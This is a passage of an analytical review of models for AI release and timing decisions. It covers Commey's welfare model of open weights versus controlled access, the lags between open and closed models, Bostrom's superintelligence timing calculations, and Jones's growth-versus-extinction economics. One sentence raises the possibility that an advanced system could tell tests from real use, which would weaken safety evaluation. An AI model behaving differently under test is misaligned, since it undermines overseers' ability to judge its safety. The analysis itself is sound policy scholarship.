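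The developer chooses among four policies. It can keep the model hosted or otherwise controlled, or give selected defenders access first and publish the weights later, as a longer and more open version of Project Glasswing. It can also publish the weights immediately, either with default safeguards or with minimal restrictions. Commey scores each policy with a welfare function:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

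Here b is the flow of benefits, including privacy, competition and local control, and H is the flow of harm. I is a one-time expected loss that arises mainly because nobody can recall published weights. The discount rate ρ is 0.35, so harm a year away counts about 30 percent less than harm today.

The harm has two parts. Misuse by opportunistic attackers grows with public access. The other part depends on the gap between what sophisticated attackers can do and what defenders can do, and it grows faster than the gap does. Defenders close more of the gap when many of them take part, because extra maintainers cover software that a central team would never look at.

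Under a restriction, each group finds an adequate substitute at a random time. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers find one at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The probability that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), where λ is its rate. After one year, that probability is 39 percent for the sophisticated attackers and 50 percent for the defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it adds more to the defenders' expected ability at that date. Opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes in this scheme, so they gain nearly the full value of the release.

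Withholding helps most when sophisticated attackers are slow to find a substitute and there are many opportunistic attackers. It can do harm when attackers find substitutes quickly and defenders don't, because the restriction then mostly hampers the defenders. In a simplified version with linear damage, Commey proves that there is exactly one rate of substitution at which the better choice changes, provided that control is better when attackers never find a substitute and release is better when they find one at once. There is no such rate if opportunistic misuse is so severe that control is always better, or if the benefits are so large that release always is.

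Giving defenders access first works only if they install their protections before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. For defenders who deploy at rate μ during a window of τ years, the probability is:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

At baseline, selected defenders need about five months on average and the best window lasts 1.72 years, which gives a 72 percent chance of success. If defenders instead need two years on average and attackers need three months, a one-year window gives only an 11 percent chance, and extending it indefinitely barely raises that chance.

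### What the welfare model recommends

Commey then compares the four policies at the baseline and at 2,048 other combinations of thirteen inputs. The last column shows the results of repeating the comparison with wider ranges for every input.

| Policy | Welfare at baseline | Best policy, reference ranges | Best policy, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders first, then open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% | about 24% |
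| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights, minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The percentages are shares of the combinations tried, not probabilities. They also depend heavily on the analyst's choices. Under narrow ranges, controlled access comes out best in only 7.7 percent of combinations. Within the reference ranges, its share rises from 2.5 percent in the quarter of combinations with the least opportunistic misuse to 38.2 percent in the quarter with the most. Its share falls from 31.5 to 6.5 percent as the assumed benefits of openness grow, a bigger change than the speed of attackers produces.

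The same is true in the baseline, where open weights with safeguards bring 0.74 more in benefits over time than controlled access and incur 0.38 in irreversible losses. The difference, 0.36, is slightly more than their overall lead of 0.35, so expected harm from attacks is almost the same under the two policies. Open release beats control here because of two numbers that Commey assumed, the value of openness and the loss from never being able to recall the weights. Commey describes all the baseline values as illustrative and lists six quantities that need to be measured before the model is used for a real decision.

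### How long the delay lasts

One of those quantities is the time attackers need to find a substitute. The lag between closed and open-weight models is a rough estimate of that time.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a broad index of ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier, and the lag grows daily until somebody releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. There is no clear long-term trend, since Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025.

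The lag in hacking ability is longer. In October 2026, Barry found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In July, AISI had measured a lag of four to seven months for older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry and AISI used different tests, so the lag may not have grown since July.

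These figures show that withholding has limits. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had already made Anthropic's caution pointless. That was premature, because CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was still well short of the best closed models. But by late September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's had arrived. Anthropic's decision in April to withhold that model therefore gave defenders roughly five months before attackers could download something comparable.

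A lag of six and a half months corresponds to a rate of about 1.85 a year, nearly twice Commey's baseline. If only that rate changes in Commey's equations, publishing immediately with safeguards still scores −1.11, while giving defenders a one-year window falls to about −1.15. Publishing immediately becomes the best policy once attackers need less than about nine months on average.

That result depends heavily on how well the safeguards work. Commey assumes that they deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse, which is hard to reconcile with the tests of GLM-5.3. If they deter only 20 percent, immediate publication drops to −1.86, below both a two-year window for defenders (−1.54) and permanent control (−1.64). Current evidence suggests that substitutes arrive faster than Commey assumed, which favours release, but also that removable safeguards work less well, which favours withholding.

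The lag is also an imperfect stand-in for the attackers' rate. A spy agency might steal a model long before an open one catches up, while a small gang may be unable to run the open one, since a model like Kimi K3 needs, on Moonshot's recommendation, at least 64 specialised chips. When the substitute is a free download, defenders and opportunistic attackers get it on the same day. Commey's equations don't include this. Opportunistic misuse stays low in them for as long as the developer withholds its model, even after somebody else has published an equally good one, so they overstate what a long restriction prevents.

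A delay of several months can still be worthwhile if defenders use it. If defenders deploy as fast as Commey assumes and a substitute for the withheld model takes six and a half months on average to appear, defenders finish first about 58 percent of the time, even with no planned public release. If defenders need two years on average, they finish first 21 percent of the time. Open-source software was patched slowly after Project Glasswing, which suggests that many maintainers are closer to the two-year case, so funding maintainers might help more than a longer delay.

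### When a rival has already released

Some developers have written marginal risk into their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

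Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2024 and 2025. Under it, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. It would have to acknowledge the total risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Meta's framework of February 2025 doesn't need a separate clause, because its thresholds already depend on whether a model would make possible a catastrophe that existing tools would not.

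GLM-5.3, which has strong hacking skills and weak safeguards, is the kind of release these clauses cover. A developer with an equally skilled model could argue that its own cybersecurity classifiers now inconvenience honest users and stop hardly any attackers. That argument would fail for the best closed models, which are six months ahead of GLM-5.3. The clauses would therefore keep safeguards at the frontier, but each safeguard might last only about six months.

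The developer itself judges whether a rival's release is dangerous enough to justify relaxing its own safeguards, and it would save money by relaxing them. An assessment by CAISI or AISI would be better evidence than the developer's own. Commey's distinctions also matter here, because a rival's release may give opportunistic attackers capabilities they lacked without helping sophisticated ones.

### Small steps and total risk

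The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that a series of releases can each pass the test and still add up to a large danger. Suppose a release is acceptable if it adds no more than 5 percent to the yearly damage from AI-assisted crime, compared with what people can already download. Twenty releases that each add 5 percent multiply the damage by about 2.65, though every developer can truthfully say that its own release added little.

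The reasoning can also go wrong in a single step. If two developers are each about to publish a model that would cause $10 billion of damage, and a second release would add no further damage, each can say that its own release makes no difference. Both publish, and the damage occurs. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a similar case in which two people shoot a victim at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed. Parfit held that each acts wrongly because together they kill someone.

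Commey's model is open to the same objection. It assumes that substitutes arrive at a fixed rate from outside, but each developer's release can serve as a substitute for another developer's model. Commey notes that DeepSeek's publication of R1 in 2025 shortened any advantage an American company could gain by withholding a similar model. If every developer took the others' releases as given, substitutes would arrive faster for all of them.

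The usual reply is that one developer can't lower the total by abstaining. Once attackers have an equivalent model, withholding another one gives up its benefits and its help to defenders without reducing the attackers' ability. Commey analyzes the case of a hostile state that already has a substitute. Releasing with safeguards is then better if the yearly gains to users and defenders, minus any new opportunistic misuse, exceed ρ times the one-time loss. With ρ at 0.35, net gains would have to exceed $350 million a year to justify an irreversible loss of $1 billion.

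This reply is sound when the rival's model is already public. It is much weaker when the rival is only expected to publish, because the forecast may be wrong and each developer may be waiting to see what the other does. A developer that holds back for a few months can see whether the rival publishes. The first developer to publish also has no earlier release to point to, so an honest assessment of marginal risk would still attribute most of the danger to that release.

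Each release may add only a little risk, but these small steps can accumulate, and no developer can solve that problem alone while it competes with others. A government could compare every release with the models available on one fixed date, so that the small increases are counted together. If applied strictly, that rule would eventually block a model no more capable than one people can already download for free, which would deprive its users of some benefit without protecting anyone. The government could exempt such models, count only the risk a release adds beyond them, and set a yearly limit on the total for all developers. It would then need to measure marginal risk, which the NTIA found very difficult in 2024.

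## Bostrom's calculation of when to build superintelligence

In the cases so far, restrictions mostly lasted days or months and mostly kept people from better software. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers a much larger trade-off in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He asks how long people should wait before launching superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, if it could either give everyone centuries of healthy life or kill everyone. He compares the choice to risky heart surgery for a patient who will die without it.

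Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, and leaves future generations for later work. This restriction makes the arithmetic possible because the loss from extinction is then finite, consisting of the years that living people had left. That loss and the forgone benefits of AI can both be measured in life expectancy. Bostrom writes that his results don't by themselves support any particular policy.

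### Now or never

The simplest version of the calculation allows two choices, launching now or never launching. Launching raises life expectancy if the chance of surviving the launch, multiplied by life expectancy with superintelligence, is greater than life expectancy without superintelligence.

Without superintelligence, Bostrom gives the average person 40 more years, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. Someone who faced that risk every year would live about 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007). If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

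(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This gives x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. It is the break-even probability calculated in years of life, because never launching gives up 1,360 years and avoids a possible loss of 1,400.

The limit falls quickly if the gain is smaller. It would be 33 percent if superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40. Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, where he told a critic that he wasn't calling a 97 percent risk acceptable, only saying that, on these assumptions, life expectancy rises at any risk below that level.

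### How long to wait

A patient can also postpone surgery until a better surgeon is available. In the next version, safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying of other causes. Let p₀ be the risk today and r the rate at which it falls. People die at a rate m₀ before the launch (1/40, or 2.5 percent a year) and m₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). The best wait in years is:

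t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

It is best to launch immediately if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, and otherwise to wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, r is 0.105 and the threshold is about 19 percent. At that point, another year of research would raise the chance of surviving the launch by about 2 percentage points. But about 2 percent of people would die during that year who would otherwise have survived the launch, so waiting longer would gain nothing.

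The first column of results below shows the row of Bostrom's timing table for safety progress of 10 percent a year. Each later column keeps the previous assumptions and adds one more.

| Risk if launched today | Life-years only | With 3% discounting | Life after launch twice as good | Diminishing value of extra years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
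| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 20% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | Launch now | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 17.4 years | 12.8 years | 14.1 years |
| 99% | 15.9 years | 17.8 years | 13.2 years | 14.4 years |

Both fast and slow safety progress can shorten the best wait before launch. Starting from a 50 percent risk, progress of 50 percent a year shortens the wait to 3.9 years because the safety work is soon done. At 1 percent a year, the best choice is to launch now because waiting would lower the risk so little.

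Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which favours an early launch. That rate gives the right average lifespan, but it implies about 200 million deaths a year among today's 8.2 billion people. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 percent of the population. The current rate is this low because most people are still far from old age. At that rate, the threshold would be about 6 percent instead of 19, and a 50 percent starting risk would justify waiting about 20 years instead of 9.4. The right answers are somewhere in between, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

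### The refinements

Discounting future years favours a later launch. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a 1,400-year life expectancy is worth about 33 years today, and the ordinary 40 years are worth about 18. Because the longer life is then worth less than twice the ordinary one, the tolerable risk in the now-or-never choice drops from 97 percent to about 44 percent.

A better quality of life after the launch favours launching earlier. If each later year is twice as good, the tolerable risk in the now-or-never choice rises again to about 72 percent. But with 10 percent safety progress and 3 percent discounting, even an infinitely good future wouldn't justify an immediate launch at a risk above about 34 percent, because waiting would improve the chance of reaching that future.

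Most people value ten extra years more if they have 30 left than if they have 1,390 left. Bostrom represents this with a standard utility function in which the value of a life grows with its discounted, quality-adjusted length raised to the power 0.74, a figure he takes from health economics. This makes the best launch date later. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best wait is 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is still about 21 percent.

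That exponent may overstate people's willingness to gamble. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. But someone with this utility function would accept up to a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double the discounted value of their remaining life, a gamble most people would probably refuse too.

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, but he doesn't calculate the effect. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose, and the old and sick may not live long enough to benefit from a later, safer launch. He considers an opposing view that would favour the young and a longer wait, which is that a person who has reached about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. He rejects it because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence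 is supposed to cure. Even now, many very old people value the time they have left. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

Bostrom's conclusion that the refinements shift the answer without overturning it is fair for the row above, but not for every row. With a 50 percent risk and safety progress of 1 percent a year, adding discounting changes the answer from launching now to waiting 29 years, and then doubling the quality of later life changes it back to launching now. Nobody knows which row applies, because no one has measured how fast safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe.

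### Moving quickly and then pausing

So far the calculation has assumed that people could launch superintelligence at any time. A more realistic version divides the wait into the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists and a deliberate pause between then and full deployment. Bostrom doesn't draw a precise line between AGI and superintelligence. He expects safety work to progress fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can study the actual system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He expects progress to slow as they run out of easy problems.

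In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and safety work lowers the risk by 5 percent a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls by 70 percent a year for 3.6 months, then by 25 percent a year for another year, and slowly after that. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years, the combined length of the two faster periods. If it starts at 20 percent, the best pause is about nine months, and at 1 percent there should be no pause.

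If the decision-maker could also speed up development, the best plan in this scenario would be to skip the five years and still pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom's motto for this strategy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On his assumptions, it raises the risk at launch from about 20 percent to about 26 percent, which he accepts because the launch comes five years sooner.

The strategy depends on the size of the burst of safety progress, which Bostrom chose himself. People plausibly learn more from a real system than from guesses about a future one. But if an advanced system can tell a test from real use, researchers may learn less from it than he expects. If the burst is small, people will have given up five years of safety work for little gain.

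Tests also let the decision depend on what researchers find. Bostrom adds a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. He assumes that the decision-maker starts with no idea which of seven values, from 1 to 99 percent, is the true risk. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another scenario, it shortens the pause by two years and raises the risk slightly.

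### How a pause can do harm

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause when it matters. If a pause exempts national security, AI work may move from companies to the military, where outsiders see less of it. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so AI would advance much more suddenly when it ends. Governments might build a system of surveillance and control to enforce the pause, or they might never lift it.

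Several of these dangers depend on who imposes the pause. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead over its rivals, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, but may outlast its purpose. A worldwide prohibition, such as the one Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose, is the most likely to become permanent, since AI development couldn't continue anywhere.

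Bostrom's preferred kind of pause is probably too short for his own strategy. He writes that any developer's lead is now a few months at most, while the best pause in the five-year scenario is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 50 percent. The leader would therefore need its rivals or a government to join in, which would reintroduce some of the dangers he lists. He suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest computing centres are idle.

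In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that several items on the list describe failed pauses, and so don't count against a successful one. That's true, but a government can only choose to attempt a pause, so the chance of failure counts against attempting one. The same applies to rushing to AGI and then pausing, because that plan fails badly if the pause never happens.

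### Whose interests count

In 2003, Bostrom argued that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely, because so many people could live in the future. His new paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves all of those future people out. In a comment on the paper, habryka compared its perspective to that of someone who doesn't want to die and is indifferent to killing others, and called this "deeply sociopathic". By the same reasoning, habryka wrote, any earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a remote chance of immortality.

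Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible ethics and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He also thinks governments act more as if they serve their present citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever live. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

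An earlier model by Binder, which Bostrom cites, shows how much depends on this choice. In 2021 Binder asked when to launch if the only goal is for humanity to survive and flourish. Under the model, people should wait as long as the chance of a successful launch grows by a larger percentage each year than the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If that background risk is 0.1 percent a year and the risk from AI falls by a tenth each year, they should launch when the AI risk reaches about 1 percent. Starting from 50 percent, that takes about 38 years. The 9.4 years in Bostrom's table comes from nearly the same formula, but he uses a person's yearly chance of dying instead of humanity's yearly chance of extinction.

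Binder's model also implies that a new safety technique could make things worse. A government that fears for its own survival faces a higher background risk than humanity as a whole, so it would accept a higher AI risk when deciding whether to launch. The technique could lower the AI risk just enough for that government to launch, while the risk is still too high for everyone else.

Even a little concern for future generations changes Bostrom's results considerably. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the calculation for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future people. With a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk at launch from about 19 percent to about 6 percent.

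That 10 percent loss is an average, and people would not share it equally. At the present death rate, about 640 million people would die during the extra ten years and lose the entire benefit. But lowering the risk by 12 percentage points would prevent about a billion expected deaths among people now alive. With a realistic death rate, then, waiting around ten years may be best even for someone who cares only about the living.

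### What people want besides a longer life

In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people also want their children to be happy, the world to continue and their surroundings to make sense to them. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He argued that concern for ageing parents favours an earlier launch and may roughly cancel out concern for children, which favours a later one. He said the wish for the world to continue was outside the paper's scope.

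The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that many people would recognise their own wishes in these calculations. He imagines asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks most people would find the question mad and wouldn't accept even a 1 percent chance, let alone 20 or 95 percent.

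Häggström offers no survey, and the evidence on concern for future generations is mixed. A commenter under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cited research by Schubert and colleagues, who found that people, when asked directly, do not regard human extinction as uniquely bad. That somewhat supports Bostrom's focus on people alive today, but it doesn't show that people would take a large risk of dying soon in exchange for a very long life, which is a separate assumption.

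### The medical benefits

Nearly all the forgone benefit comes from assumed medical progress. In Bostrom's calculations, everyone's risk of death falls to its new level on the day of a successful launch. Elsewhere in the paper, he expects medical advances from AI just below AGI to save few lives at first, because treatments need clinical trials and then time to reach the whole world. A superintelligence might design treatments much faster, but people would still have to test, make and distribute them.

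Some people might also never receive the treatments. A commenter under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would barely rise above 40. Giving priority to the worst off would then count against an early launch, because the poor would bear the risk without living longer. Another commenter objected that Bostrom considers no result worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. But Bostrom also leaves out the possibility that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which he notes would make a higher chance of misalignment tolerable.

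Bostrom conceded that he had picked the 1,400-year figure somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even at quite high levels of risk. He added that if future years are discounted and each extra year adds less value, even billion-year lifespans wouldn't make an immediate launch best in every ordinary case. His reply answers the objection that the lifespan figure is too large, but doesn't address whether the treatments might come late or reach only a few people.

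Medicine might also lengthen lives without superintelligence, and Bostrom accepts that this would greatly reduce the harm of waiting. He writes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, a 50-year wait would carry less risk of death than a ten-year wait does now. A commenter complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom replied that progress has been slow and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he sees as another reason to pause late.

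### Consent

A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who had refused. Häggström would require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He thinks requiring unanimous consent would be too much, since it would amount to a ban. He calls it "shockingly elitist" that the paper doesn't mention consent.

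Kulveit had similarly complained that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's preferences. Bostrom answered that one can analyse the trade-offs to inform a decision without settling who should make it. He also expects the actual decision process to be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks it makes sense to work out which way each group should push it. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give a developer any right to act on the result.

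Consent is a problem for delay too. A majority of healthy people could vote to wait 20 years, and many people who are old or ill would die without having agreed to the delay. Bostrom expects the two groups to disagree, since the best date depends on how long someone can wait. Under Häggström's majority rule, the larger group would decide.

Häggström also accuses Bostrom of using the stated scope as a "deniability clause", which lets him argue for haste and then disown the conclusion. Bostrom does state the paper's limits clearly, and the title mentions "existing people". But he also writes, without qualification, that the appropriate analogy is surgery, not Russian roulette. Surgery is a good analogy only if future generations don't count, because a failed operation doesn't prevent anyone else from being born.

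### Whether delay is a harm

Two commenters under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued about whether delaying medical progress harms people or only denies them a benefit. One wrote that people who stop a cancer cure from being developed in time have harmed the patient who dies, whatever they call it. The other replied that a scientist who retires a year before they would have found a cure hasn't harmed future patients, and that justifying a harm takes stronger reasons than justifying a failure to help.

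The first commenter then compared a government that forbids AI research to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head. The comparison works best when a ban keeps an existing treatment from a patient. It is weaker for superintelligence, because nobody has built it and launching it might kill the patient. Whether delay counts as a harm makes no difference to the life-expectancy calculation, since a lost year counts the same either way. It does affect the burden of evidence, because if delay is a harm, the people who want it have to justify it.

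## Economists' estimates of how much growth to give up for safety

Bostrom measured the stakes of AI mainly in years of life. Economists also count how well people live in those years, chiefly by how much they consume, so they can weigh faster growth against the risk of extinction. Some ask how much income people should give up to lower that risk, or how quickly to adopt a technology while still learning whether it is dangerous.

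### Growth against a chance of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent for each year it runs, but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and Jones values a year of that person's life at about $250,000, or roughly six times as much. A 1 percent chance of losing every future year is therefore about as bad as a 6 percent cut in consumption. This is less than the 10 percent gain, so people should keep the AI running. If the risk were 2 percent a year, it would be about as bad as a 12 percent cut, and they should never switch the AI on.

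As people get richer, another dollar matters less to them and another year of life matters more. They should stop once

v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption c, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. In this example g/δ is 10, so people should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption instead of six.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists describe with a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction.

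In a second version, people face the whole risk once, when they adopt the AI. Consumption then either grows by 10 percent a year instead of 2 or immediately becomes infinite. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting, first if AI doesn't change the death rate and then if it halves it, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
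|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth justifies only a 7.1 percent risk of extinction, because well-being has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, an average American is at 6 today and could never get above 7, and ordinary growth would close part of that gap anyway. When γ is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing, and many economists use values above 1. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also finds that values above 1 justify very little extinction risk.

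The ceiling doesn't apply to longer lives, since extinction and ordinary death both take away years of life. In Jones's equations with γ at 2, halving the death rate would justify an extinction risk of about 26 percent even if growth stayed at 2 percent. Also raising growth to 10 percent would increase that limit only to 29 percent. Bostrom's limits are so high largely because he counted years of life.

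Poorer people should accept more risk in exchange for growth. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only two and a half years' consumption, and should accept a yearly risk of up to 4 percent for 10 percent growth, compared with up to 1.7 percent for the average American. This result depends on Jones's assumption that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, so that poor people share in the growth.

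The high limits when AI lengthens lives also depend on what would happen without AI. Jones compares adopting the AI now with never adopting it, and assumes that the death rate never falls without it. If medicine would halve the death rate within 30 years anyway, the same equations with γ = 2 and 10 percent growth give a limit of about 15 percent instead of 29 percent.

Jones notes that it may be best to delay until safety research has lowered the risk, but he doesn't calculate the effect. His equations can still show how much a delay must lower the risk to be worthwhile. Suppose γ is 2, growth with AI is 10 percent and the risk today is 4 percent. If AI brings only growth, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.12 percentage points. If AI also halves the death rate, the threshold rises to about 0.6 points. *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs*, a forum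 post that adds pauses to Jones's model, was corrected in August 2025 because its original code had failed to find the best pauses. With the corrected code, some pause is best in certain cases.

### Spending to reduce the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. He starts from the value of a statistical life, which is what a large group would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, though this doesn't mean that any of them would accept $10 million to die. American agencies use a value of about $10 million when they write safety rules.

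At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger will arrive within the next 20 years, people could spread the payment over that time, at $5,000 a year, or nearly 6 percent of GDP. This is the most they should pay to remove the whole risk, and they should pay less to remove only part of it. Economists also estimate the value of a statistical life from much smaller risks, which people can pay to avoid without giving up much else, so the $10 million figure may not apply to a risk this large.

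Jones compares this with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk that he puts at about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so he suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. The comparison shows that people will give up a lot to avoid dying, but Jones says there is little sense that 4 percent was the right amount. People also knew that the virus was killing others and that staying at home would help, whereas nobody has comparable evidence about AI.

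The full model recommends spending 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. These are its main assumptions, with the result when one of them changes:

| Assumption | Baseline | Range in simulations | Best share of GDP if changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without any spending | 1% | 0 to 2% | 8.3% if the risk is 0.5% |
| Part of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0 to 100% | 5.9% if 20% |
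| How much of that part one year's GDP removes | 50% | 0 to 99% | 7.2% if 20% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million | 8.3% if $5 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 | 10.2% if 20 |

Jones ran ten million simulations with values drawn from these ranges. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones recommends spending at least 1 percent a year in most scenarios. These calculations give no weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

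However, the recommended shares are inconsistent with Jones's own value of a life. Under the baseline assumptions, spending a full year's GDP would cost $85,000 a person and lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, a reduction worth $25,000. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person and lower the risk to 0.67 percent, a reduction worth about $33,000. The equations in the March 2025 version of the paper seem to include ten years of spending in the protection but only one year in the cost.

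If the cost covers all ten years, the best amount to spend under the baseline assumptions is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile only when the risk is above roughly 2 percent, and at 5 percent the best share is between 8 and 9 percent of GDP. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Someone who accepts those estimates can still defend spending on the scale Jones recommends, but defending it at a risk of 1 percent also requires believing that the risk can be reduced more cheaply, or caring about future generations.

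### Learning while adopting

In Jones's models, people can't find out how dangerous AI is and change course. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can adopt a new technology one sector at a time. The new technology improves faster than the old one, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that adopted it can't switch back. The paper's example is secondary education, where schools might be unable to get rid of language models even after it became clear that students were learning less.

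Society learns by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. In their numerical example, people start out believing there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous, in which case the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' rule, that probability falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40. Adoption should start in the sectors where the damage would be smallest and spread as people grow more confident. Waiting again has option value, since a sector that hasn't adopted the technology can still choose whether to do so.

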